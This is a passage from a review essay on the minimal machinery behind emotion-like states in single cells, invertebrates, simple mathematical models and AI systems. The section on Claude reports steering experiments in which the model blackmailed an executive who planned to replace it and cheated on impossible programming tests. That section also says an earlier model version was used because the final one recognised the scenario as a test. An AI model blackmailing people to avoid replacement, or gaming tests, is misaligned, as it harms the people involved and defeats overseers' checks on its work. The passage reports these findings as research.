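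Van De Poll and van Swinderen also propose that valence is an ancient mechanism that helps animals improve their predictions about the world. This is a hypothesis about evolution, not a measurement of valence in jellyfish. If approach and avoidance are enough for valence, it is older than neurons, because bacteria swim towards sugars and away from some poisons.

Even a single cell can change its response as an irritation continues, much as an octopus switches from camouflage to escape as a threat gets closer. In the early twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Jennings described what happens when particles keep hitting *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached to surfaces in ponds. It may first bend away, then reverse the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contract, and finally let go and swim off. Its response to a particle therefore depends partly on the earlier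 ones, which requires some kind of memory.

If scalability, persistence and valence were enough for an emotion-like state, *Stentor* would arguably have one, and the minimum number of neurons would be zero. Accepting that conclusion would make the term much less useful. The alternative is to give most of the weight to generalization, which would mean testing whether a *Stentor* cell irritated by particles also responds differently to something unrelated, such as a change in light.

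### Size and organization

The main argument against judging by neuron count is that extra neurons don't help if they do separate jobs. A million independent reflexes would need several million neurons and still wouldn't form a central state. A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly, but Adolphs doesn't count its hunting as emotional behaviour because the circuit controlling it is too simple. That objection would still apply if the rest of the larva's brain were ten times larger.

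Very small insects can also retain many behaviours despite their reduced brains. *Arthropod spatial cognition* describes wasps and beetles with about 10,000 brain cells or fewer that still fly, mate and, in the wasps' case, search for hosts. In one wasp species, only 215 brain neurons have nuclei, but the total number of neurons is higher because most lose their nuclei as the insect matures and remain in the brain.

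As insect brains shrink, they seem to lose proportionally fewer of the neurons that release neuromodulators. The parasitic wasp *Trichogramma evanescens* has about 37,000 brain neurons, roughly a twenty-sixth of the honeybee's 960,000. But according to *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains*, the honeybee has only about twice as many serotonin neurons, 3.5 times as many dopamine neurons and five times as many octopamine neurons. If emotion-like states depend mainly on neuromodulators, a tiny wasp may have most of what they require. However, small brains may have kept these neurons because a brain needs a certain number of them to work, in which case the number of neurons does matter for these particular kinds.

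A small nervous system can also do more than its number of neurons suggests. Raji and Potter point out that processing power depends on the number of connections and the variety of neurons as well. The review *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience* explains that neurons release ordinary transmitters together with several neuropeptides, so one worm neuron can send more than one kind of signal.

It is harder to say which kind of neural organization matters. *An illustrated physiology of nervous systems in invertebrates*, published by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, emphasises that the worm's nervous system and vertebrate brains both have highly connected hubs linked to one another in a central core. But airline networks also have connected hubs, and hubs alone would not meet Adolphs's structural threshold.

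The fly's wiring diagram should let researchers look for the fan-in/fan-out architecture that the threshold requires. Dorkenwald and colleagues have traced pathways from light receptors to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. But a map of synapses does not show which neuromodulators are active or how long their effects last. Biologists had had a wiring diagram of the worm for decades, but Tee and colleagues still needed mutants to discover that neuropeptides shorten the worm's response to a shock.

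### How many states can a small nervous system have?

It is still reasonable to think that size matters, because a small nervous system may be unable to keep many states distinct. Even small nervous systems have plenty of possible activity patterns. If each neuron could only be on or off, *n* neurons would have 2ⁿ patterns, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and a 91-digit number for 302. But a pattern is useful as a state only if it lasts, other neurons respond to it selectively, and it has a distinct effect on behaviour. In a worm, the neurons that hold a "threat" pattern may also have to control crawling or feeding, so the patterns would interfere with one another.

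Noise adds another limit. Suppose that *N* neurons represent how intense a state is by their average activity, and that each neuron's activity varies randomly by an amount *σ*. If the neurons vary independently, the error in the average is

*σ*/√*N*.

A group of 2,500 neurons could distinguish about ten times as many levels of intensity as a group of 25. The advantage is smaller in practice, because the activity of neurons that share inputs tends to vary together.

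These limits would affect how many states an animal has and how finely they vary, but they don't imply that a small nervous system has none. The worm has several. It sleeps before it moults, and on food it switches between roaming over long distances and dwelling in one place. Tee and colleagues argue that the response to shock differs from roaming, because worms need food and serotonin to roam but speed up after a shock even when either is missing. A few hundred neurons are therefore enough for several lasting patterns of behaviour. They seem much less likely to support separate states corresponding to fear, anger and disgust, but no experiment on worms has come close to testing that.

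### Species and primitives

In the table below, "shown" means that at least one experiment found the feature and that the obvious alternative explanations are unlikely. "Disputed" means that the relevant evidence has another plausible explanation, and "untested" means that the experiments did not measure the feature properly. The marks for one species can come from different experiments, so four "shown" marks do not prove that a single state has all four features. The generalization mark refers to a state that carries over into a different situation, even if researchers have tested only one or two behaviours there. The bumblebee's neuron count comes from a related species.

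| Organism | Neurons | Scalability | Persistence | Valence | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 810,000–960,000 (brain) | Untested | Shown | Disputed | Shown |
| Bumblebee | About 560,000 (brain) | Untested | Shown | Disputed | Shown |
| Crayfish | Perhaps 100,000–1 million (brain) | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Fruit fly | 140,000–200,000 (brain) | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
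| Sea slug *Aplysia* | About 18,000 | Disputed | Disputed | Shown | Disputed |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Disputed | Shown | Disputed | Untested |
| Single cell *Stentor* | 0 | Disputed | Disputed | Shown, if avoidance is enough | Untested |

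## Mathematical models: the least machinery that reproduces the results

A single number that rises with each threat and fades between threats can reproduce much of what the flies did under the shadow. A model's builder knows everything in it, which nobody does for a fly, so if the model behaves as the fly did, the behaviour needs no more machinery than the model has. The fly may still produce it in a more complicated way.

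### The leaky integrator

The model that Gibson and colleagues used is a leaky integrator, which follows the equation

τ d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + input.

Here *x* is the intensity of the state, d*x*/d*t* is how fast it is changing, and the input is whatever the threat adds at that moment. The constant τ (tau) sets how long the state lasts. Without input, *x* shrinks by the same proportion every second, falling to about 37 per cent of its starting value after a time τ and to about 14 per cent after 2τ. With a steady input, *x* climbs towards the level of the input and stays there.

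In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, the input was the flies' exposure to shadows. The researchers could not measure the state *x* directly, so they assumed it existed and showed that it could account for the flies' responses. Fitting such a model means adjusting its constants, such as τ and the effect of each shadow, until its predictions match the animals' behaviour as closely as possible. Separate reflexes would not fit the data, because the flies' responses built up when the shadows came close together.

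A good fit shows that one decaying quantity is enough to describe the behaviour, but the fly may have more than one, and the fit does not show where in the fly any such quantity is located.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example do not come from the experiment. Suppose each shadow adds 1 to *x*, the shadows come 3 seconds apart, τ is 20 seconds, and the fly returns to its food when *x* falls below 0.5.

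After one shadow, *x* is 1. It takes 20 × ln(1/0.5), or about 14 seconds, to fall to 0.5. If a second shadow arrives after 3 seconds, *x* has fallen only to 0.86, so the new shadow raises it to 1.86. A third shadow 3 seconds later raises it to 2.60.

| Number of shadows | *x* just after the last shadow | Delay before the fly returns (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 33.0 |
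| 5 | 3.79 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 5.58 | 48.2 |

The delay outlasts the shadows (persistence) and is longer after more of them (scalability), so one variable produces both features, as Anderson and Adolphs suspected some circuits might. The model also reproduces the effect of spacing. If the five shadows come 30 seconds apart, *x* mostly fades before each new one arrives, and the delay is only 19 seconds.

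Each extra shadow adds less to the delay than the one before. Doubling *x* adds 14 seconds, however large *x* already is, and however many shadows pass 3 seconds apart, the fly stays away for no more than about 53 seconds after the last one. In a different model, the fly might gather evidence of safety at a steady rate and return when it has enough. If the evidence it needed grew in proportion to how far *x* was above 0.5, the delay after ten shadows would be about ten times the delay after one, compared with about three and a half times in the leaky integrator.

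The smooth decay could also be an artifact of averaging. Suppose each fly is either alarmed or calm, and an alarmed fly has a 5 per cent chance of calming down each second. No fly's alarm fades gradually, but the average over many flies falls smoothly, with a τ of about 20 seconds. If more shadows alarm more flies, the average delay also grows with the number of shadows. To distinguish this from a leaky integrator, researchers could look only at flies that are still alarmed when the shadows stop. If alarm is a switch, those flies should stay away equally long, on average, after one shadow and after ten.

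The model also predicts that a fly will be moving at about the same speed whenever it starts to eat again, because a single variable, *x*, controls both running and feeding, and *x* is 0.5 at that moment regardless of how many shadows the fly has seen. Researchers could check this by measuring speed when flies resume eating. If flies were moving faster after ten shadows than after one, the model would need at least two variables.

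The tunnel recordings that Kajtor and colleagues made public could help measure τ. The shadows in those recordings came an average of 52.2 seconds apart. If each shadow adds 1 and τ is 20 seconds, *x* should average about 0.4 just before the next shadow. If τ is two minutes, it should average about 2.3 once the session is well under way.

### What *x* could be in a fly

An ordinary chemical could work as a leaky integrator. If each threat releases a little of it and the body breaks down a fixed proportion every second, its concentration follows the equation exactly. In *Internal States and Behavioral Decision-Making* (2014), Kennedy, Asahina and colleagues proposed a similar role for tachykinin in the aggression of male flies. Activating a cluster of three to five neurons that contain tachykinin makes males more aggressive. They suggested that the concentration of tachykinin could set how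 intense the aggressive state is, and that its slow breakdown could make the state last. They did not yet know whether activating those neurons caused lasting aggression.

Neurons can also keep a state going. Kennedy and colleagues describe experiments in which light briefly activated P1 neurons in male flies that were alone. The flies extended a wing, as they do when they sing to a female, and kept doing so for many minutes after the light went off. When the light activated pIP10, a neuron that carries commands out of the brain, the wing moved only while the light was on. Isolating males beforehand strengthened the effect of P1 but not of pIP10. So P1 influences a lasting state, while pIP10 controls the movement more directly.

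In *Neurons that Function within an Integrator to Promote a Persistent Behavioral State* (2020), Jung, Anderson and colleagues reported that activity persists in pCd neurons, which are further along the pathway, but not in P1 neurons. Flies need pCd for the lasting courtship and aggression that P1 causes. In the equation, P1 only supplies the input, and pCd is part of whatever holds *x*. Activating pCd alone had little effect, but it strengthened and prolonged courtship or aggression when the male could also sense a female. The state therefore changes how the fly responds to a cue instead of causing the behaviour by itself.

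These neurons control courtship and fighting, so they may not be the ones that respond to a shadow. But they show that a fly's brain contains something like a leaky integrator.

### A toy agent

A leaky integrator can do more if *x* affects more than one behaviour. A simple agent, which could be a few lines of code, might run faster as *x* rises and eat only when *x* is below a limit that rises with hunger. With a limit of 0.5, the agent returns to food 40.5 seconds after five shadows, as in the example. A hungrier agent with a limit of 1 returns after about 27 seconds. The agent takes more risk for food when it needs food more, although it decides when to eat only by comparing *x* with the limit.

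The agent can also avoid threats. According to IRCN (2023), flies in the air-puff experiments chose a route without puffs when one was available. The agent would tend to do the same if it turned round whenever *x* was rising. Bacteria escape poisons in a similar way, changing direction more often when conditions get worse.

Next, let *x* reduce the time the agent spends in lit places, so that

time in the light = 40% / (1 + *x*).

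An undisturbed agent spends 40 per cent of its time in the light, and a stressed agent, with *x* = 4, spends 8 per cent. A simulated drug that cuts the effect of *x* on light avoidance to a sixth raises the stressed agent's figure to 24 per cent. These percentages match the Bordeaux group's 2015 figures for unshocked crayfish, strongly shocked crayfish and shocked crayfish given chlordiazepoxide. The perfect match is no evidence for the model, because the formula has three adjustable numbers and there were three results to match.

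The agent's other similarities to the crayfish are more interesting because they need no adjustment except a longer τ. The drug has no effect on an unstressed agent, because there is no *x* for it to act on. It also leaves the agent's speed unchanged, because it acts only on the link between *x* and light. With τ set to 30 minutes, avoidance increases with the length of the shocks and then levels off. The agent spends 16 per cent of its time in the light half an hour after the shocks, and 33 per cent after 90 minutes. The second figure is close enough to 40 per cent that the difference could go undetected in an experiment with small groups.

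Finally, let *x* change how the agent treats ambiguous cues. In the signal-detection formula that Procenko and colleagues used for bumblebees, a boundary *B* separates the colours that a bee treats as signalling a high reward from the rest. If *B* = 3.38 − 0.83*x*, an undisturbed agent chooses the high-reward chamber for the middle colour 66 per cent of the time, and an agent with *x* = 1 does so 31 per cent of the time. According to the fitted model, undisturbed bumblebees behaved like the first agent and shaken bumblebees like the second. The second agent looks pessimistic because it needs more evidence before it accepts an ambiguous cue as a good one.

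The agent now meets all four emotion primitives with only one changing quantity and a handful of fixed numbers. Its state persists, comes in degrees and makes it avoid things, and a shadow changes how it responds to food, light and coloured screens. It would also pass the test from the fly's daily clock, because any change to *x* itself changes all these behaviours together.

Animals may generalize by equally simple means in some cases. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* mentions fish that startle at a brief sound and then startle more strongly at a looming object. The two signals may simply add up in neurons that receive both. In that case, a threat detected by one sense changes the response to a threat detected by another, but the effect might be limited to the startle response.

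### Where the toy agent fails

The leaky integrator cannot reproduce one result from roundworms, the simplest animals that researchers have tested in this way. Worms kept moving fast for about a minute after a two-minute electric shock, but for only about 30 seconds after a four-minute shock. In the model, *x* never falls while a steady input continues, so a longer shock cannot have a shorter after-effect. A model of the worm needs at least one more variable, perhaps for how its senses adapt to the current.

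The honeybee results also don't fit this version of the agent. Raising the amount of evidence it needs should most change its responses to the cues it is least sure about. Shaken honeybees changed most at the punished odour, and their curve became steeper. The agent can produce a steeper curve if *x* instead makes punishment seem worse, but then its builder has used one connection to match the bumblebees and another to match the honeybees. A model that its builder can rewire after each experiment explains much less than one with fixed connections.

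The agent doesn't learn. The bees had to discover what the odours and colours meant, whereas the agent's builder supplied the meanings. Adding a basic form of learning is easy. After each trial, the agent can move its estimate of a cue's value, *V*, part of the way towards the reward *r* that it has just received:

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*).

If *α* is 0.3 and the reward is worth 1, an agent whose estimate starts at zero reaches 0.88 after six rewarded trials, the number that each honeybee received in the 2011 experiment. This rule lets the agent learn about one cue at a time, but not learn a concept such as "the same" or "different", which honeybees can learn.

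Several chemical systems seem to be at work in real animals. Crayfish that won fights had far more serotonin in their brains than crayfish that had stayed alone, but they did not avoid the light, as they should have if *x* were the amount of serotonin. Losers given chlordiazepoxide spent 54 per cent of their time in the light, but in the model the drug can never raise that share above 40 per cent, the level of an undisturbed agent. In fruit flies, Baciadonna and colleagues describe a chain of three systems through which sugar relieves the depression-like state that follows long vibration. Neurons that release octopamine activate neurons that release dopamine, which activate neurons that release serotonin. A model with a single number could reproduce the recovery, but it could not predict what would happen if an experimenter blocked one link and activated the next.

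The agent also can't tell whether it can control a threat. Baciadonna and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which two flies received the same bursts of heat, but only one could stop the heat by walking. The fly without control later walked more slowly, paused more and escaped less effectively. A leaky integrator of heat exposure would give both flies the same *x* and predict the same behaviour. To reproduce the difference, the agent would have to track whether its own actions made the heat stop.

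A single number also loses information about what caused it. In the agent, *x* = 3 means the same thing whether shadows or shocks produced it. In mice, neurons that stay active after a threat also encode whether the mouse met a real rat or only heard one. Neuroscience News' *How Fear Persists in the Mouse Brain* reports that Ann Kennedy built neural networks to test two explanations. Only networks that combined the two reproduced both the lasting activity and the information about its cause.

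Choosing among defences is harder for the agent than varying their strength. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, compared drives to the pressure of a liquid that releases different actions as it builds up. The agent can copy this by running when *x* is above 0.5 and hopping when *x* is above 3. In the worked example, it would begin to hop at the fourth shadow. But real animals facing the same level of threat choose different defences depending on their circumstances. Flies that are walking slowly when something looms are more likely to freeze than to flee. Devineni and Scaplen also describe flies whose wings researchers had clipped or glued. These flies lost their usual attraction to light, and some avoided it, although the test involved no flying. Damage to other body parts did not have this effect. The change may protect flies that can't take off, because predators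 can easily catch them in the light. The agent would need to monitor its own body to do the same.

Most of these failures can be fixed by a simple change, such as adding a variable or a rule. But an agent with all of these fixes would no longer be a single leaky integrator. Given the agent's success with the primitives, there are three reasonable ways to treat them.

### Accept that emotion-like states are cheap

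One option is to accept that simple systems can have simple emotion-like states. This follows if an emotion-like state is an internal state that works as an emotion does, and a single variable can work that way. Few researchers defend this position outright. Anderson and Adolphs came closest in 2014, at least as Paul and Mendl read them. Baciadonna and colleagues attribute rudimentary systems for arousal and valence to single-celled organisms, but don't call these systems emotions.

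A simple device can have the properties used to identify emotion-like states. Suppose a flashing lamp warms a stone, which cools between flashes. The stone's temperature above that of the air is approximately a leaky integrator. If a thermometer on the stone controls a toy car's speed, steering and headlights, the car has a persistent, scalable state that affects several behaviours. If the car also drives away from the lamp, it has valence. Calling this state emotion-like adds little to saying that the car's behaviour depends on recent flashes, so Barrett's complaint that "bodily control" could replace "emotion" in most sentences seems fair.

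The best reply is that a simple explanation can still be an important discovery. In the car, one quantity controls several behaviours because someone built it that way. Whether one quantity does the same in a fly is an empirical question. The evidence from animals is mixed, and none of the animals passes the test of coordination as neatly as the toy agent. The tachykinin neurons that make flies avoid a black square do not make them walk faster, and chlordiazepoxide changed a crayfish's avoidance of light but not its blood glucose.

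Fruit flies and crayfish would qualify under this approach. Honeybees probably would too, although nobody has properly tested scalability in them and researchers still dispute the valence of their state. The approach is consistent, but calling an animal's state "emotion-like" in this sense doesn't by itself show that the animal deserves protection or probably has feelings.

### Ask for more than the primitives

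Many researchers set stricter criteria. Rolls requires that the animal be able to learn an action to get a reward or avoid a punisher. Baciadonna and colleagues want evidence from behaviour, decision-making and physiology together. Birch and colleagues include trade-offs between threats and rewards among their criteria for sentience.

The best evidence of integration across many functions comes from honeybees. Bees that meet hornets retreat to the nest, dance less to recruit other foragers and give stop signals. Baciadonna and colleagues report that feeding bees dopamine reversed these effects. In other experiments, a chemical that the body turns into dopamine made bees less averse to the predator and restored their ability to smell and learn. Dopamine therefore influences much of what a threatened bee does, although it could affect each behaviour separately.

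Prolonged vibration also affects flies broadly. They walk less, court less and respond less to sugar, but their attraction to light doesn't change, so weakness alone doesn't explain the effects. In crayfish, serotonin changes light avoidance, walking speed and blood glucose, but the maze experiments tested only one kind of choice.

Honeybees and flies easily meet a requirement to learn, and the experiments on shaken bees and flies relied on this ability. However, a harnessed bee that extends its proboscis to an odour has learned what the odour predicts, not a new action. Free-flying honeybees do better on Rolls's criterion because they learn which flowers or targets to visit. The crayfish maze did not test learning.

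A stricter version would require the state itself to change how the animal learns. Honeybees under threat from hornets seem to meet this requirement. Flies may too, because inescapable stress makes them worse at escaping in later learning tasks. But a fly that walks more slowly would also do worse in those tasks, even if it learned normally.

There is some evidence of trade-offs in crayfish and flies. *Neural circuits underlying context-dependent competition between defensive actions in Drosophila larvae* (2025) cites work in which hungry crayfish froze instead of flipping their tails when something loomed at them. Freezing keeps a crayfish near its food, whereas a tail flip carries it away. In 2024 Cazalé-Debat, Scheunemann and colleagues reported that male flies that saw a moving shadow while courting needed a set of visual neurons called LC16 to put defence ahead of courtship. The evidence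 in honeybees is weaker. Few bees crossed a feeding area near a hornet, but a proper test of a trade-off would be whether more of them cross when the food is better.

The problem is that a programmer can easily meet each of these requirements. The toy agent already trades off hunger against threat, and one line of arithmetic lets it learn. Connecting *x* to twenty behaviours instead of four would give it broader integration without making it much more complicated. Animals can also use shortcuts. The same 2025 paper describes leeches that ignore touch while they feed. Feeding blocks the signals from their touch sensors before they reach the central circuits, so the leeches do not weigh the touch against the food.

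The requirements can also exclude clear cases of emotion. A person with severe amnesia may learn very little about a danger but can still be frightened by it. Learning is therefore better treated as evidence of a rich nervous system than as part of the definition of an emotion.

Meeting the requirements together would be harder, because a single state would have to change learning, trade-offs and the choice of defence in ways that suit the particular threat. No experiment has tested all of this in the same flies, crayfish or honeybees.

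### Look at the organization first

The remaining option is to count the primitives as evidence only in animals with a rich enough nervous system. Adolphs's recent work comes closest to this, for example when he excludes hunting by zebrafish larvae because the circuit behind it is simple. On this view, staying away from a lit place for half an hour is evidence about emotion in a mouse but not in a toy agent.

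People ordinarily reason about evidence this way. For example, a cough suggests an infection in a person but not in a car engine. This reasoning also excludes the toy agent without changing the primitives.

But it is hard to say which kind of organization should count. The toy agent already has the fan-in/fan-out shape that Adolphs looks for. Shadows, shocks and shaking can all raise *x*, and *x* controls running, feeding, light avoidance and choices. If the agent fails, it must be because it has too few inputs and outputs or because one number is too simple a representation. Someone then has to say how many would be enough, and Adolphs expects convention to settle much of that question.

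A richly organized nervous system also doesn't make every result from an animal better evidence. Mice, like sea slugs, have reflexes that stay stronger after an injury, and having a whole brain above the reflex doesn't turn it into an emotion. Experimenters would still have to show that the richer part of the nervous system produced the behaviour. The conclusion would then rest mostly on that direct evidence about the circuit, and the general richness of the brain would add little.

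None of the three animals clearly meets this requirement yet. The fly comes closest, because researchers have its wiring diagram and have found neurons that make it avoid a small dark object after a threat, but they have not traced a single representation of threat that drives all its defences. In crayfish, shocks and lost fights both lead to light avoidance, so their behaviour suggests that the two causes converge on a shared state. In honeybees, dopamine has broad effects, but nobody has shown that shaking and hornets act through the same circuit.

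The table below sets out how the three animals do on each added requirement.

| Added requirement | Fruit fly | Crayfish | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat changes many functions | Yes, but perhaps through separate systems | Partly | Yes, but perhaps through separate effects of dopamine |
| The animal learns | Yes | Not tested in the maze | Yes |
| The state changes learning | Possibly, after inescapable stress | Untested | Probably, under threat from hornets |
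| The animal trades safety against other goals | Yes, against courtship | Yes, against food | Suggestive evidence only |
| Known circuit that combines threats and drives many responses | Partly traced | Inferred from behaviour | Not traced |

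## Tests on artificial agents

A toy agent can pass the tests for an emotion-like state because its builder connects one number to several behaviours. Agents that learn are more interesting to test, because nobody programs each of their responses. Researchers have reported emotion-like changes in agents that learn by trial and error and in language models, which learn from human text. Other researchers have turned the fly's wiring diagram into a running simulation, though mainly to study feeding and grooming.

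### Agents with a mood

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring reward. The simplest version uses the same rule as the toy agent, which moves its estimate *V* of a cue's value part of the way towards each reward *r*. In 2015 Eran Eldar and Yael Niv, who study learning in people, proposed adding a mood that rises after pleasant surprises, falls after unpleasant ones and fades in between. The mood changes how good the next reward seems. In a simplified form of their model,

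new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* + *m* − *V*),

where *m* is the mood.

Suppose *α* is 0.3 and two identical agents meet a new cue that brings a reward of 1. One has just had a windfall, so its mood is 0.5, and the other has just had a loss, so its mood is −0.5. After one trial, the first agent values the cue at 0.45 and the second at 0.15. Even if both moods then return to zero, the gap takes about five more trials to shrink from 0.30 to 0.05.

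This agent's mood lasts, comes in degrees, can be positive or negative, and carries over from a windfall to an unrelated cue. It also changes what the agent learns, which nobody has tested in crayfish. Eldar and Niv found a similar effect in people who described their moods as unstable. An unexpected win or loss on a wheel of fortune changed how much those people valued the slot machines they played next.

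But the agent has a mood only because a programmer gave it one. If the model predicts what people do, that is evidence about people, but little evidence about whether learning agents in general have moods.

A lasting change that nobody programmed would be more informative. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) mentions two examples in agents that had never learned from text. In one, researchers trapped agents among punishing outcomes and afterwards described them as helpless. In the other, Nikishin and colleagues found that agents that fitted their early experience too closely were worse at learning the rest of their task.

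Neither change is clearly emotion-like. A trapped agent learns that no action helps, and it may apply that lesson later, much as the flies under the shadow may have remembered the food patch as dangerous. The second result looks more like an injury than a mood, because the agents lost an ability. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish losing an ability from a changed disposition, in which an agent can still do something but tends not to. Shocked crayfish, for example, could still walk into the lit arms. The trapped agents would be better evidence if they also became more cautious in a new task with different cues and actions.

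The Bordeaux group had to compare different crayfish, but researchers can copy a trained artificial agent exactly and give only one copy the bad experience. Any consistent difference between the copies must then come from that experience.

### Anxiety scores in GPT-4

An early test on a language model resembles the crayfish experiment, with a distressing story in place of the shocks and a relaxation exercise in place of the drug. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a questionnaire that measures how anxious a person is at that moment. They ran it between November 2023 and March 2024, on a version OpenAI has since replaced. The questionnaire has 20 items, such as "I am tense", and total scores range from 20 to 80.

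Without a story, GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average, which in a person would indicate little or no anxiety. After a first-person account of a trauma, about 300 words long, it averaged 67.8; scores of 45 or more count as high. The score ranged from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military trauma. When a relaxation exercise followed the trauma, the reported average was 44.4, though the 25 scores in the published table average 45.3. Neutral text raised the score less than the traumas did and, when it followed a trauma, lowered it less than the relaxation exercises did.

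The experiment could not show whether the effect persists. The researchers sent each item as a separate request with the whole story in front of it, so they never asked GPT-4 about its state after the story was removed. Reading the story did not change the model itself, so the score should have returned to about 30 in a new request without it. The University of Zurich, where some of the researchers work, said it was also not yet known how the effect develops in longer conversations.

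The researchers measured only answers to the questionnaire. They cite earlier work in which anxiety-inducing text also made a language model's answers more biased. That is closer to generalization, but it has the same weakness if the text is still in the model's context when it answers.

The scores also have a simpler explanation. A language model learns to predict the next word in human writing, including psychology textbooks, questionnaires and accounts of trauma. It can use those patterns to predict how someone who has just survived an ambush would respond to "I am tense", and how that response would change after a relaxation exercise. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor, and Ben-Zion told Fortune (2025) that AI models don't experience human emotions.

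Schulz and Scheuber checked 43 studies for this problem. Each study had either described a machine in psychiatric terms or tried to produce the kind of state those terms describe. In most of them, the researchers also tested an unexposed copy of the same machine, but no study excluded the possibility that the machine was simply extrapolating from human writing. They suggest asking other language models to forecast the result. If those models can predict the change in score, it does not distinguish an internal state from a continuation of the text. A change that the models repeatedly fail to predict would be a good reason to look inside the machine.

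### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 emotion words and, for each, had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion, without using the word.

As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. The researchers averaged the activations across the stories about desperation and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a "desperate" vector, a pattern that grows stronger when desperation is relevant to the text. They could measure this pattern in any conversation. They could also add it to the activations or subtract it, which is called steering.

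The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said their pain was gone and asked for more Tylenol, and only the dose already taken varied. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was dangerous. The main dimension along which the vectors differed also correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a simple analysis of the emotion words might give a similar result.

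Steering is the more important test, because it shows whether the patterns affect what the model does. The researchers first had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" change and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

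Steering also changed how often the model behaved badly. In one scenario, Claude played an email assistant and discovered that it was about to be replaced and the executive in charge was having an affair. (The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too good at recognising the scenario as a test.) In another, it had to write a program to pass tests that no honest solution could satisfy.

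| Behaviour | Steered away from "desperate" | Not steered | Steered towards "desperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing the executive | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Cheating on one programming task | 0% | 30% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks, the cheating rate was about 5 per cent with the strongest steering away from desperation and about 70 per cent with the strongest steering towards it. Steering with a "calm" vector had the opposite effect on both blackmail and cheating.

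Altering one pattern therefore changed several behaviours together, as altering the fly's daily clock does. The "desperate" vector meets this standard better than the flies' tachykinin neurons, which control only avoidance. Claude also differs from S.M., the patient who could describe what frightened people do but did not behave that way herself, because its concept of desperation affects its behaviour.

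Steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so the effects don't reduce to good and bad moods. A little extra anger made blackmail more common, but with a lot of anger Claude revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. This resembles the octopus's switch from camouflage to ink, except that the researchers chose how intense the anger was.

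The "desperate" vector came from stories about desperate people, and desperate people in stories threaten and cheat. Steering with it may therefore make Claude continue the text as though its own character were desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this. They describe the assistant as a character that the model writes, somewhat as a novelist would, but they point out that the character's choices determine what the model does. They are right that this matters in practice, since a blackmail email does the same harm whatever produced it. This is separate from whether the model has a state of its own, as a frightened fly would.

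The observation that most resembled the animal experiments involved no steering. While Claude worked on one of the impossible programming tasks, the "desperate" vector grew more active as its attempts failed, then less active when a trick passed the tests. Repeated failures, rather than a sad story in the prompt, caused the increase, much as repeated shadows caused the response in the fly experiment. This is only one transcript, though, and Claude may have learned the pattern from human writing, which often describes programmers getting frustrated when their code fails.

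### Whose state, and for how long?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories, so the vectors do not belong to Claude's character in the way that a fly's state after a shadow belongs to the fly. The model does represent the current speaker and the other speaker separately, but it uses the same two representations whichever of them is the assistant. This is one reason to agree with the conclusion of *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) that the strongest current evidence is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

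The vectors also mostly track whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Earlier text can still influence the vectors. When a user described an anniversary party, the "happy" vector was less active during the description if the user had first written that the marriage had been going badly than if it had been going well, although the words about the party were identical.

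To look for a more lasting state, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character hid it or was talking about something else. It was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the situation, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The researchers found no convincing sign of an emotion that stays active throughout a conversation.

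Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a language model may not need a persistent emotional state. A model like Claude uses a mechanism called attention to retrieve information from any earlier point in the conversation. A character can behave consistently because the model keeps looking up what happened, without holding an emotion in between. They therefore doubt that persistence is a fair requirement for such models.

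Dropping the persistence requirement seems too generous, because persistence separates a state from a drawn-out response. It is harder to decide whether the earlier text of a conversation is part of the model's memory or part of its surroundings. If it is memory, an effect that continues after the distressing passage ends counts as persistent, as it would in an animal that remembers a threat. If it is part of the surroundings, the same effect does not show persistence, because the stimulus is still present.

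An experiment could make the question less dependent on definitions. Researchers could let a model fail repeatedly at one task, then give it an unrelated task in the same conversation. In half of the conversations, they would replace the record of the failures with a neutral summary of the same facts. If the failures changed the model's behavior only when it still had the original record, the wording would explain most of the change. If the change persisted with the summary and faded gradually over later tasks, it would look more like the states in flies and crayfish.

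### Changes in processing

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, raise a different objection to the Claude study. They argue that, for as long as it lasts, fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares them to act. In their view, steering only changes which words a language model produces, and each step of the model's calculation has a fixed structure that no emotion can reorganise.

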